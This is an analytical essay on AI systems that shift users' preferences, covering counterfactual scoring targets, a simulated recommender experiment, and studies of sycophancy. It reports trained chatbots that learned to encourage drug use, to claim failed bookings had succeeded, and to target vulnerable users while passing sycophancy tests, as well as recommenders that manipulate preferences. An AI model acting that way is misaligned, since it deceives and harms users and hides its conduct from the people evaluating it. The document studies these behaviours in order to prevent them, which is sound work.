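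The same post considers detecting manipulation without a counterfactual, by rescaling the scores attached to different human values. This would make no difference to an AI that couldn't influence people, but a manipulative AI would start pushing them toward different values. Armstrong notes that the test would miss an AI that turned people into yes-men who agree to anything it suggests, because it would do so under a wide range of scoring rules.

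Another post, *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, states the underlying condition. What the agent learns about its goal should depend only on some outside fact that it can't control. Armstrong illustrated this with a sheet of paper. If the agent's goal is whatever was written on the paper an hour ago, the agent can only try to find out what that was. If the goal is whatever will be written on the paper in an hour, the agent can set its own goal by writing on it. In the counterfactual version, the goal is whatever would have been written there in an hour if the agent had done nothing, which the agent can try to work out but can't change.

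One difficulty is that there may be no fact about what a person would have preferred without the AI. In the comments on the post, one reader accepts that people have many everyday values at the start, such as wanting to have a nice time, but doubts that they already have preferences about the long-term future that are detailed enough to act on. This reader thinks people can form such preferences only through reflection. Another reader replies that these values are already implicit in the way a person's brain works, and asks why people should otherwise care about the result of the reflection.

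In his own reply, Armstrong treats this as a matter of degree. The everyday values stay the same across many counterfactual situations, while the far-reaching ones depend much more on the details. Alice would probably dislike hunger under any default policy, but her views on how society should develop might differ a great deal from one default to another. The designers' choice of default therefore partly determines which of these views she is counted as having.

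### The choice of default

It isn't always clear what it would mean for an AI to do nothing, which seems the obvious default. A recommender system, for example, has to show something. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers who measure how far social media algorithms amplify content also need a neutral baseline, and disagree about which to use. The most common choice is a feed in reverse chronological order. Others compare the algorithm with a different recommender, random recommendations or no platform at all.

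Each of these would shape people's preferences in its own way. A chronological feed gives more space to people who post often. Random recommendations may give every post an equal chance, but they would introduce a reader to subjects he would never have looked for. Without the platform, he would spend the time on something else, which would also affect his preferences.

The default policy could instead be to learn what people want, as in the grid, where π^safe goes straight to the user. But a policy aimed only at learning might pressure people heavily to get answers. If the default policy interrogates Alice, her counterfactual preferences are the ones she would have after the interrogation.

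The default becomes harder to choose as AI spreads. If "without the AI" means without this one assistant, the default world still includes Alice's search engine, her news feed and her friends' chatbots, and their effects on her preferences count as natural. Now suppose a million people use copies of the assistant, and each copy's default removes only that copy's influence. Together the copies could change what a whole society wants, while each would count most of that change as something that would have happened anyway.

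If designers instead imagine a world without AI, the Alice in that world might have a different job, different news and different friends, and it isn't obvious why her wishes should govern the real Alice's life. Switching the assistant off today isn't a neutral default either if Alice has come to rely on it, because losing it would affect her. Carroll and colleagues still find a default useful for theory, but they recommend extra caution about influence in settings where the default is hard to define.

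### Predicting how a person would have changed

Even with an agreed default, someone has to estimate what preferences it would have produced. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) explains why this is harder than ordinary forecasting. A model trained on users' records can predict how their preferences would develop from now on under a new recommender. But earlier recommenders have already influenced those users, so the forecast doesn't show what they would be like if the new one had been in place since their first visit. To estimate that, the system has to infer each user's probable initial state from their record, then predict how it would have developed under the new recommender.

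Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent can learn to estimate the preferences people would have had without it if preferences arise from causal mechanisms that work the same way in the actual and counterfactual worlds. They see this as an advantage over inferring people's true preferences directly, which requires designers to specify by hand how people's words and actions relate to what they really want. An error in that specification can mislead the agent. Both approaches can take a lot of computation.

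Nobody can check the prediction for a single person such as Alice, because nobody can observe her both with and without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues describe how a system could use data from many people to learn how preferences change, if people in the same mental state change in the same way and the data cover all the relevant situations. But as AI spreads, fewer people will have preferences that developed without it, so there will be less evidence about a default world without AI.

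### Which changes of mind count

A counterfactual-preference target allows changes that the frozen target rules out. In the cooking game, a robot that served the player's initial taste for plates gained by keeping him away from the onions. If he would have carried an onion to a pot on his way back without the robot, his counterfactual θ moves to ½, and an onion and a plate add equally to the score. The robot then loses nothing if he comes to like onions, so it has little reason to keep him away from them.

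An AI with this target can also prepare for changes in people's preferences. Everitt and colleagues contrast such an AI with the ignoring agent, which accepts corrections but never plans for them. An agent that is unsure which preferences people will develop can keep several options open, which may make it more careful about side effects. For example, a household robot that expected its owner to take up gardening would have a reason not to pave over the lawn.

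The target accepts preference changes that would have happened without the AI, whether or not they are improvements. If Alice would have gone back to preferring fast food out of boredom, or because an advertiser influenced her, the assistant serves that preference.

The opposite problem, which Everitt and colleagues point out, is that the agent may disregard a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under π^safe. Suppose the assistant tells Alice, truthfully, that her diet is dangerous for someone taking her medication, and she drops it. The change counts if her doctor would have told her the same thing, but if she would never have found out, the assistant keeps acting on her earlier wish to follow the diet. Hearing it from her doctor may not count either if she made the appointment because the assistant suggested it.

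Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation and stress that people have preferences about how their preferences change. The counterfactual formula instead separates changes that depend on the AI from those that don't. A pupil who comes to love maths through a tutoring program has changed in a way that he and his parents may welcome. But if he would have gone on hating maths without the program, the formula scores his lessons as if he still hated it. Carroll and colleagues similarly object that natural-shift scoring gives up the chance for AI to help people develop better preferences than they would have reached without it.

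### Clickbait

In the example that Carroll and colleagues call Clickbait, a recommender can show a reader either news or clickbait. A reader who still trusts the recommendations rates clickbait higher. After seeing it he becomes disillusioned, gives lower ratings and prefers news. The following ratings are made up but fit this description:

| | Reader who trusts the recommendations | Disillusioned reader |
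|---|---|---|
| News | 5 | 2 |
| Clickbait | 8 | 0 |

Carroll and colleagues use news as the default, because a recommender based on upvotes would probably show it, though they call the choice somewhat arbitrary. Under this default the reader never becomes disillusioned, so natural-shift scoring uses the trusting reader's ratings at every step. Ten steps of news score 50 and ten steps of clickbait score 80, so the system shows clickbait every time. A longer horizon increases clickbait's lead by three points per step.

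Real-time scoring comes much closer to what the reader would want. Ten steps of clickbait earn 8 on the first step and nothing after that, while ten steps of news earn 50. The system does best by showing news for nine steps and clickbait on the last, when there are no later scores for it to reduce. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

The recommender in this example can't raise its score by changing its reader's preferences, and his disillusionment is only a side effect of what it shows him. It serves clickbait because his uninfluenced preferences favour clickbait. They do so because, in the default world, he never finds out what a steady supply of it is like. His disillusionment is a sensible reaction to experience, but the formula leaves it out because the recommender caused that experience. The Writer's Curse works the same way, since Derek would never learn that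 he hates the life of a poet if he never tried it.

A default policy that showed only clickbait would lead to better recommendations here. The counterfactual reader would be disillusioned from the second step on, and his ratings would favour news by 2 to 0, so the system would show clickbait once and news from then on. A default that influences people as little as possible can therefore be the wrong choice when their mistakes come from lack of experience.

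### How the two designs compare

The table shows whether each design takes account of a change in Alice's preferences, depending on how it came about.

| Why Alice gives up her diet | Frozen present preferences | Rolling present preferences | Counterfactual preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her doctor advises it, and would have done so anyway | Ignores the change | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| The assistant soothes her | Ignores the change | Accepts it | Ignores it |
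| The assistant tells her something true that she would never have found out | Ignores the change | Accepts it | Ignores it |

The counterfactual target can separate the doctor's advice from the soothing, but it requires choosing a default and making a prediction that nobody can check, while a present-preference target requires only an estimate of what Alice wants now or wanted at the start. For short tasks, the extra work makes little difference, because her preferences would hardly change by themselves and the counterfactual target is almost the same as the frozen one. The counterfactual target matters more for an assistant that stays with her for years, but the prediction is also least reliable over that period.

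Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. The agent would use counterfactual preferences but plan as if nobody would ever change how it learns them, so it would have no reason to resist such a change. If its predictions of those preferences began to cause trouble, the user could switch the agent to her current preferences. This would help a reader tired of clickbait, but probably not Alice, who is satisfied with her assistant and sees nothing to correct.

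## Experiments on AI systems that shift their users' preferences

Bob, Alice, Derek and their ratings are invented. Only an experiment can show whether a trained system would act on such incentives, and whether a different target would stop it. In 2022, Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan, Stuart Russell and Dylan Hadfield-Menell ran one on a simulated recommender system, described in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. The simulation let them read each user's preferences directly, which nobody can do with real people.

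### A recommender and its simulated users

In the simulation, a user's preference and an item of content are both directions on a circle. Engagement is the cosine of the angle between them, so an item scores +1 if it points the same way as the preference and −1 if it points the opposite way. At each step the recommender offers a slate, which is a mix of content in chosen proportions, and the user picks one item. The probability of picking item x is proportional to

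(share of x in the slate) · exp(β · engagement from x),

where β sets how reliably users pick what they like. Suppose a slate holds equal amounts of a perfect match and its opposite. At β = 1 the user is about 7 times as likely to pick the match, and at β = 4 about 3,000 times as likely.

What users see also changes what they like. After seeing a slate, a user expects later slates to consist mostly of whatever was most common in it. Her tastes tend to shift toward ones that such slates would satisfy, though her current tastes limit the shift. The researchers adapted this rule from an economic model in which people partly choose their own preferences.

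They also made β vary around the circle, with peaks of 1 at 80° and 4 at 270°. Users near a peak choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Both peaks act as attractors. Users start around 130°, and under random recommendations most drift to the nearby peak at 80°. A recommender that plans ahead has an incentive to move them to 270° instead.

A company would not know the rule by which its users' preferences change. The researchers therefore generated 10,000 trajectories of 10 steps each, in which users interacted with a mixture of existing recommenders, and trained a neural network on 7,500 of them to infer preferences from slates and choices. The network was given the formula for choices but not the rule for preference change, and it still predicted users' next preferences almost as well as an exact calculation with the true rule.

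### Scores with and without the penalty

The researchers then trained recommenders by reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to maximise its reward. The unpenalised recommender maximised engagement as users experienced it at each step, which is real-time scoring. The penalised one maximised the sum of three terms with equal weights:

r(x_t, u_t) + r(x_t, u_0) + r(x_t, ũ_t).

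Here r(x, u) is the engagement that item x gives a person with preference u, and x_t is the item the user picks at step t. The first term uses her live preference at that step. The second uses her initial preference, so it is a frozen present-preference target. The third uses ũ_t, the preference she would have had by then under random recommendations. It is a counterfactual-preference target, close to natural-shift scoring, with a random recommender as the default policy. Ideally, the researchers would have used the preferences of a user who could see and take in all available content, but they used random slates as a practical substitute.

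They also trained *myopic* versions of both recommenders, which consider only the current step. The table gives average totals for recommenders trained on the simulated users themselves and scored by those users' true preferences. The paper calls this oracle training and evaluation.

| Recommender | Live preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, unpenalised | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
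| RL, unpenalised | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| RL, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised RL recommender did to its users roughly what the AI did to Bob. It got the most live engagement by shifting their preferences toward ones that made engagement easy to get. Its recommendations had about zero value by users' initial preferences and negative value by their natural preferences, the ones they would have developed without the recommender. The penalised version kept users' preferences much closer to their initial or natural ones. It got about 30% less live engagement, a loss the researchers describe as slight.

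The unpenalised myopic recommender pushed users toward the same region, but less strongly. It can't plan to change preferences for later gain, so this shift is a side effect. Adding the penalty to the myopic version helped less than adding it to the RL version, because a myopic system doesn't account for how the current slate will affect users' later preferences.

A real company could not let a manipulative recommender train on its customers, so the researchers repeated the training inside the neural network's model of the users. Evaluated with the users' true preferences, the unpenalised recommender scored 6.40 on live engagement, −1.24 by initial preferences and −1.83 by natural preferences. The penalised recommender scored 5.48, 5.61 and 4.43 on the same three measures, nearly as good as with oracle training.

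The model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders than for training them. It estimated the unpenalised recommender's score by natural preferences at +1.48, but the true score was −1.83. It still ranked the penalised recommender higher overall, but a designer who looked only at the +1.48 estimate would have thought the unpenalised one mildly good for users by their natural preferences. The network was also somewhat worse at estimating counterfactual preferences than at its other tasks, even in a world this simple.

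### A mixture that still contains live preferences

The penalised objective gives a third of its weight to live preferences. The recommender still gains on that term by moving users to 270°, but it loses more on the other two. Let v be the weight on live preferences, with the rest split equally between initial and natural ones. Using the table's figures, the unpenalised RL recommender's behaviour scores 7.49v − 0.585(1 − v), and the penalised one's scores 5.28v + 5.39(1 − v). By this rough estimate, the manipulative behaviour scores higher once v exceeds about 73%. That figure compares only these two recommenders. One trained at an intermediate weight might shift users part of the way, so some manipulation could begin to raise the score well below 73%.

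The experiment shows that adding protected terms can change what a trained recommender does. It doesn't show whether either target would be enough alone, or how much each contributed, because the researchers trained no recommender on only initial preferences or only natural preferences. Every term scores outcomes by somebody's actual or hypothetical preferences, so the experiment provides no evidence about an objective with a moral-truth component.

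The recommender can also raise the second term through its behaviour, by keeping users' tastes from changing. The researchers acknowledge this and say they do not want a system that actively tries to keep preferences static. They combined several imperfect measures partly to hedge against the faults of each.

The other limits come from the simulated world. The researchers placed the attractors so that the system would benefit from manipulation, and they say that this won't be true of every real setting. The method also needs a formula for how people choose. Moderate errors in the formula did little harm to the predictions, but larger ones made them worse. The simulation represents a preference as a single angle that changes only through what the user expects to see next, while a real person's preferences may change because she has learned something about the world. The experiment supports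 the method where its assumptions hold, but it can't show how often real recommenders have an incentive to manipulate users or act on it.

### Chatbots trained on simulated thumbs

The experiments on language models described below test whether the manipulation problem arises when developers train a chatbot on its users' reactions. They do not test either target.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model by today's standards, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users. There were four kinds of conversation:

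- In therapy talks, users wanted encouragement for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to give it.
- In political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with users, however extreme their views.
- When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users that the booking had gone through.
- When users were undecided about a harmful action such as trying a cigarette, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more of them went ahead.

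The model had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all of these conversations, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. When only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and treated everyone else properly. It then scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users.

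Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data made little difference to the therapy chatbot, even when it was up to three quarters of the training data. In the booking task, using a second language model to discard harmful conversations before training stopped the chatbot from lying about successful bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

Only the undecided users come close to having their preferences changed. Those who took the harmful action had a good experience, which could raise their later ratings, so the chatbot gained by influencing what they did. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic. In the therapy and political conversations, the chatbot mostly told people what they already wanted to hear.

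Neither target would obviously have helped these users. For a user who already wants encouragement to take drugs, a present-preference target leads to reward lock-in, and a counterfactual-preference target does no better if nothing else would have changed his mind. An undecided user has no settled preference for the target to protect. The booking is the easiest case, because the customer wanted a ticket from the start and didn't get one. But the chatbot would have to be scored on whether the ticket exists, not on a rating from a customer who believes it does.

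### Real users and flattering answers

A commercial model showed a milder version of the problem in April 2025. As OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains, an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but users who tried it in advance liked it, and OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

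According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This approach resembles real-time scoring over a longer horizon and uses neither a present- nor a counterfactual-preference target. It would help against flattery that users later resent, but not in a case like Alice's.

Several studies suggest why ratings reward this behaviour. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an "objective" chatbot 3.66 for respect on average and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The ordinary version did not differ significantly from the sycophantic ones. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people who had discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model were less willing to repair it, but they trusted the model more, rated its answers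 higher and were more likely to say they would use it again.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for similar patterns in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, searching for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand had severe potential to distort beliefs, which was the most common kind of severe case. In a separate set of more than 500,000 rated interactions, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, even where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings fell below average where users had acted on the AI's suggestions in ways that many of them regretted. Users thus seem to give lower ratings only when they notice the harm, and someone whose preferences have changed may never notice it.

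However, high ratings for disempowering answers don't necessarily lead to training that encourages them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts which answers people would prefer and supplies the reward in training. They generated up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, and kept the response that the preference model scored highest. This did not change the rate of disempowering answers much. The preference model had been trained to reward honesty and harmlessness as well as helpfulness, which may explain why its scores favoured such answers less than the raw ratings did.

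Developers can also restrict the AI's behaviour directly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training on people's ratings. It proposes a correction that stops the model from agreeing with users' stances more often than it did before this training, while otherwise changing the result as little as possible. Like a counterfactual-preference target, the correction uses a baseline, but this baseline is the model's own earlier behaviour rather than what users would have wanted. The correction would therefore leave in place any sycophancy that the model already had.

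### Measured changes in what people want

Researchers have begun to measure preference change in real users, mostly in whom they prefer to turn to for support or advice. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people whether they would rather talk about an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned each person to a five-minute chat with one or the other. Afterward, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

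Most of that gap arose because people who had talked to a stranger became less keen on AI. The group sizes in the paper imply that about 68% of the AI group and 62% of the human group had preferred an AI before the chat, and on balance the AI group hardly moved. How much the AI shifted people's preferences therefore depends on whether the default is a talk with a stranger or no talk at all. Shi and colleagues found better evidence of a lasting change in a 28-day study with 981 participants, which they ran with OpenAI. Daily conversations with ChatGPT moved people's preferences toward AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal.

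Sycophancy seems to add to this effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to discuss personal matters over three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or with no AI. At the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. Their preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with others. These effects are small, but when 500 other participants tried all three styles, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them.

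People's first reactions can also be a poor guide to later ones. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. About 2,000 British adults talked to one of the versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the difference was 4 points. Yet participants grew sadder at the thought of losing the AI. This increase was larger with the relationship-seeking versions, which also made participants more likely to want AI companionship in future.

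This creates the clickbait problem for a frozen present-preference target. An assistant scored by users' first-day preferences would keep seeking a relationship with them after much of the appeal had worn off. Real-time scoring would register the decline if it used ratings, but it could reward the growing attachment if it counted how often people came back.

Personalisation is a plausible cause of these shifts, because a chatbot that knows a user can tailor its influence. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people seek relationship advice from a chatbot on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations or had information from a survey, and others knew nothing about the user. Personalisation had some effect on how people sought advice and shared information, but several of the changes over the five days came mainly from repeated use. The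 paper also cites work on political persuasion where personalising arguments mattered less than the model's size and training. A chatbot with its memory switched off would still influence people, so it would be a poor default policy for a counterfactual target.

Telling people about the influence may not protect them either. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label. The labels changed how people saw the AI but not how it affected them.

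### Control groups as a source of counterfactual preferences

A control group can show how people like Alice change, on average, without her assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues had a group with no assigned AI, and Kirk and colleagues had a second group of about 1,500 people who talked to the AI once and came back a month later. A developer could use such groups to estimate the preferences in a counterfactual target, and run new ones from time to time to check the estimates. None of these researchers trained an AI on a target estimated this way.

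Surveys would be an imperfect way to measure users' preferences. *Constructive Alignment* collects evidence that asking people about their preferences can change their answers. For example, more people favour a medical treatment when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. Random assignment helps with comparisons between groups, since both answer the same questions, but a preference target requires knowing what people want, not just how two groups differ. Averaging the answers would also hide the most important cases if a chatbot targeted a vulnerable 2% of users, as in the simulated therapy conversations.

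Control groups now include people who have already used AI. In the four-week study by Kirk and colleagues, 33% of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the year before the trial began.

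## Weighted sums of moral truth and human preferences

In all of these experiments, the score came from somebody's preferences. A mixed objective,

U = w·M + (1 − w)·P,

also rewards the AI for bringing about what is morally good. Suppose a developer builds P with a present- or counterfactual-preference target and leaves M alone. If the AI changes what people want and nothing else in the world changes, it gains nothing. But if people then act differently, it can gain, and the whole gain may come from M.

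No published analysis of incentives seems to cover objectives of this kind. Everitt and colleagues agree with Gabriel that highly capable AI should ultimately follow moral principles, but for simplicity they analyse agents with a single task. Carroll and colleagues come closest with an objective they call *privileged reward*, which scores every step by one set of preferences that the designer considers correct, whatever the person wants at the time. A designer might choose the preferences people would have if they knew more and thought faster.

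This resembles a mixed objective at w = 1, except that the standard is an idealised person's preferences rather than a moral fact. Carroll and colleagues find that it can still reward influencing people, even away from the privileged preferences. If a designer privileged Derek's ambition to be a poet, the AI would still push him into the life that makes him hate poetry.

### The gain from a changed mind

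Let x stand for everything that happens in the world apart from people's preferences, and let θ stand for the preferences. Let θ* stand for the present or counterfactual preferences that P uses, which the AI's later actions can't affect. The objective is then

U = w·M(x) + (1 − w)·P(x; θ*).

Suppose the AI changes people's preferences from θ to θ′ while x stays the same. Neither M(x) nor P(x; θ*) contains θ, so the AI gains exactly zero at every value of w. If P instead used the preferences people ended up with, the AI would gain

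(1 − w)·[P(x; θ′) − P(x; θ)],

which is positive whenever the new preferences give the same outcome a higher score. Both targets remove this gain, and adding M doesn't restore it, so the scoring route stays closed.

Now let people act on their new preferences, so that x becomes x′. The AI gains

w·ΔM + (1 − w)·ΔP,

where ΔM = M(x′) − M(x) and ΔP = P(x′; θ*) − P(x; θ*). This is the behaviour route, which the privacy assumption would rule out if it held for people. The choice of target determines which preferences measure ΔP, but it doesn't make ΔP zero, and it has no effect on ΔM.

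Whether the AI gains overall depends on the signs of the two changes:

| | ΔP is positive | ΔP is negative |
|---|---|---|
| ΔM is positive | Gains at every w | Gains if w is above a threshold |
| ΔM is negative | Gains if w is below a threshold | Never gains |

In both of the mixed cases the threshold is −ΔP / (ΔM − ΔP).

When manipulation would make people's behaviour morally better but contrary to the preferences in θ*, a larger weight on M makes it more attractive. A larger weight can also make manipulation less attractive when M penalises its effects. An AI scored by Charlie's original preferences gained one point a day by making him anxious enough to drink more water. If M subtracted three points a day for the anxiety, the AI would gain only if w, the weight on M, was below 0.25.

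### One path is enough

The path rule gives the same result without numbers. Everitt and colleagues define an agent's utility as the sum of all the utility nodes in its diagram, so w·M and (1 − w)·P can be separate nodes. A control incentive is possible if a path runs through people's preferences to either node.

Their redesign of the recommender system adds a second node. It rewards the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. This removes the path from posts through influenced opinions to the score, provided that the model predicts what the original user would click and doesn't absorb the effects of earlier posts.

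Suppose a designer then adds an M that rewards donations to good causes. A user's opinions affect what he gives, so a new path appears:

posts → opinions → donations → M.

The system still can't gain clicks by changing opinions, but it may gain donations that way. This path remains for any nonzero w, however small.

A similar rule applies to intentions. According to *The Reasons that Agents Act*, an agent can bring about an outcome intentionally only if a path leads from its decision through the outcome to some utility node. A path to M satisfies this condition, so protecting P alone can't rule out intentional manipulation.

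### A donation at different weights

An example with invented numbers shows how the incentive depends on w. An AI can manipulate Frank into donating his savings to a charity that does a lot of good. The donation scores 10 on M, −4 on Frank's present preferences, and +6 on the preferences he would have after the manipulation. If the AI does nothing, Frank keeps his savings, and both components score 0.

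There is also a 30% chance that Frank would have come to favour the donation without the AI. The donation's score under his counterfactual preferences is therefore 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (−4) = −1.

| Preferences used in P | Score of the donation in P | U if the AI manipulates Frank | When manipulation pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future | +6 | 6 + 4w | At every w |
| Present | −4 | 14w − 4 | Above w = 0.29 |
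| Counterfactual | −1 | 11w − 1 | Above w = 0.09 |

Both targets help somewhat here, since an AI that used Frank's future preferences would manipulate him at any weight. But if the designers gave moral truth and preferences equal weight, the AI would manipulate him under either target. At w = 0.2, the two targets lead to different actions because manipulation scores −1.2 under the present-preference target and +1.2 under the counterfactual one.

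The counterfactual target protects Frank less because he might have changed his mind anyway. If the chance of that were 40%, the donation would score 0 under his counterfactual preferences, and the AI would score higher by manipulating him if moral truth had any positive weight.

This result depends on the assumption that Frank wouldn't donate without a push, even if he came to favour donating. Suppose instead that he would donate without a push whenever he came to favour it. Manipulation would then make a difference only in the 70% of cases where he would have stayed opposed, and in those cases the donation scores −4 under his counterfactual preferences. A twin network accounts for this link between his preferences and his actions, and gives a threshold of 0.29, the same as for present preferences. The natural-shifts formula still gives 0.09, because it applies the average rating of −1 in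 every case.

The thresholds also depend on the units. M and P need a common scale for w to be meaningful, and people who disagree about morality may also disagree about the scale. If the designers doubled every moral score, the present-preference threshold would fall from 0.29 to 0.17 with no change in the facts. Larger moral stakes also lower the threshold. If the donation were worth 100 on the moral scale and Frank minded it no more than before, the objective would reward manipulation whenever w exceeded 0.04.

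The example counts only Frank's preferences, but the people the charity helps have preferences too. If their wish for the money added 7 to P, the donation would score +3 by present preferences, and the AI would have an incentive to manipulate Frank even at w = 0. So the behaviour route doesn't depend on moral truth. M adds a reason to use it in cases where the result would go against everyone's combined preferences.

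### Preferences about being manipulated

Frank may object to being manipulated as well as to losing his savings. Suppose the manipulation itself scores −8 on his present preferences. P is then −12, and U is 10w − 12(1 − w), so manipulation raises U only when w is above about 0.55.

Under the counterfactual target, the new threshold is 0.47 if Frank would still have objected to manipulation after coming to favour the donation, and 0.40 if he wouldn't. Under scoring by future preferences, his objection may not count at all, because he may no longer mind once the manipulation has worked.

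Such an objection is hard to express in the existing formalism. Carroll and colleagues note that a person's reward function can include a preference about influence only indirectly, by making the influence part of the best or worst plan. Bob, for example, objects by giving the conspiracy content a bad rating. Carroll and colleagues suggest that future versions could let a person rate the change from one set of preferences to another. Someone would then have to decide which changes count as manipulation, since Frank might welcome a friend's honest argument that led to the same change.

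Even a strong objection offers limited protection if w is high. To stop the AI at w = 0.9, Frank would have to score the manipulation at −86 or lower. At w = 1, his objection would make no difference unless it also counted in M.

### When moral truth is about states of mind

So far, M has mostly depended on events outside people's heads. If it also scores their feelings or attitudes, it becomes M(x, θ), and the first step of the derivation no longer gives zero. Even if nothing else in the world changes, the AI gains

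w·[M(x, θ′) − M(x, θ)].

To illustrate the mental-state route, suppose M gives five points for peace of mind, and the assistant soothes Alice without changing what she eats. If P scores only her meals, P stays the same and the assistant gains 5w. In Frank's case, the loss in P outweighed the gain from manipulation at low weights, but here the assistant gains at any weight above zero. A present-preference target could offset this only if Alice also had preferences about her own state of mind, such as a wish to stay worried about her health until her diet improved.

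How much M depends on states of mind is determined partly by what makes a life go well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of theory. Under hedonism, only pleasure and pain matter. Under desire-satisfaction theories, people's lives go well to the extent that they get what they want. Objective-list theories include several goods, such as knowledge and friendship, and seem to allow that something can benefit a person who doesn't care about it at all.

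A hedonistic M gives the AI the most direct reason to change people's feelings. A standard argument against hedonism uses the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people pleasant illusions for the rest of their lives. Most people say they would refuse to use it. An AI with a hedonistic M could score higher on its objective by connecting them anyway, and their present preferences would count against this only with weight 1 − w.

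Desire-satisfaction theories create a less obvious problem, because they put preferences inside M. Suppose M counts Frank's own well-being and measures it by the desires he has at the time. Since the manipulation makes Frank want the donation, it adds six points to M, raising it to 16 and lowering the present-preference threshold from 0.29 to 0.20. The developer has stopped the AI from raising its score through P by changing Frank's preferences, but it can still do so through M. *AI Wellbeing* cites two philosophers who describe desire satisfaction as the dominant theory of well-being.

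Some versions of the theory would reward manipulation less. Heathwood argues that something counts only if the person is genuinely attracted to it, not merely disposed to choose it. On his view, if the AI pressured Frank into donating without making him like the idea, the donation would add nothing to his well-being. But the AI could still gain by making him like it.

If the moral truth is that people benefit from satisfying the desires they have at the time, replacing the desires in M with Frank's present ones would make M an incorrect account of morality. Designers are free to choose whose preferences count in P and when, but in M they are trying to describe something they believe doesn't depend on their choice.

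An objective-list theory avoids some of these problems, but many of the items usually listed are partly mental. An AI could increase a person's knowledge or appreciation of beauty by changing her mind in ways she would welcome. Under the path rule, this would count as a possible control incentive, just as soothing or propaganda would. The rule can be used to find where influence could further the AI's objective, but not to judge whether that influence would be wrong.

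### Moral reasons against manipulation

Many people would expect moral truth to have the opposite effect, because manipulating people is wrong. A similar hope appears in debates about whether a highly intelligent AI would destroy humanity. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) calls moral realism perhaps the most promising way out. If an objectively true morality existed and consisted of, say, the Ten Commandments, it would be more plausible that the AI would decide against killing everyone.

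But the paper adds that the hope requires the right combination of moral realism, cognitivism and internalism, all of which are disputed. Cognitivism is usually understood as the view that moral judgements express beliefs that can be true or false. Internalism is the view that judging an act to be wrong already gives some motivation to avoid it. A mixed objective doesn't need internalism, because the designers reward the AI for M directly. The content of the moral truth still matters, because a morality that prohibits killing but allows manipulation would not help Frank.

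There are good reasons to think it would count manipulation as bad. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) argues that satisfying a preference that a system has induced is not the same as flourishing. Flourishing involves commitments that people hold with adequate information, endorse on reflection and can still revise. The paper also warns that an AI could do what a person asks while gradually reducing that person's ability to change the request. On this view, Frank's later satisfaction with the donation would have little value, and the damage to his judgement would be morally bad.

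Let c be the amount M subtracts for manipulation, so that a manipulated donation scores 10 − c under M. The table shows when manipulation gives the higher score, without counting Frank's own objection to it.

| Moral cost c | Future preferences | Present preferences | Counterfactual preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At every w | Above w = 0.29 | Above w = 0.09 |
| 6 | At every w | Above w = 0.50 | Above w = 0.20 |
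| 12 | Below w = 0.75 | Never | Never |

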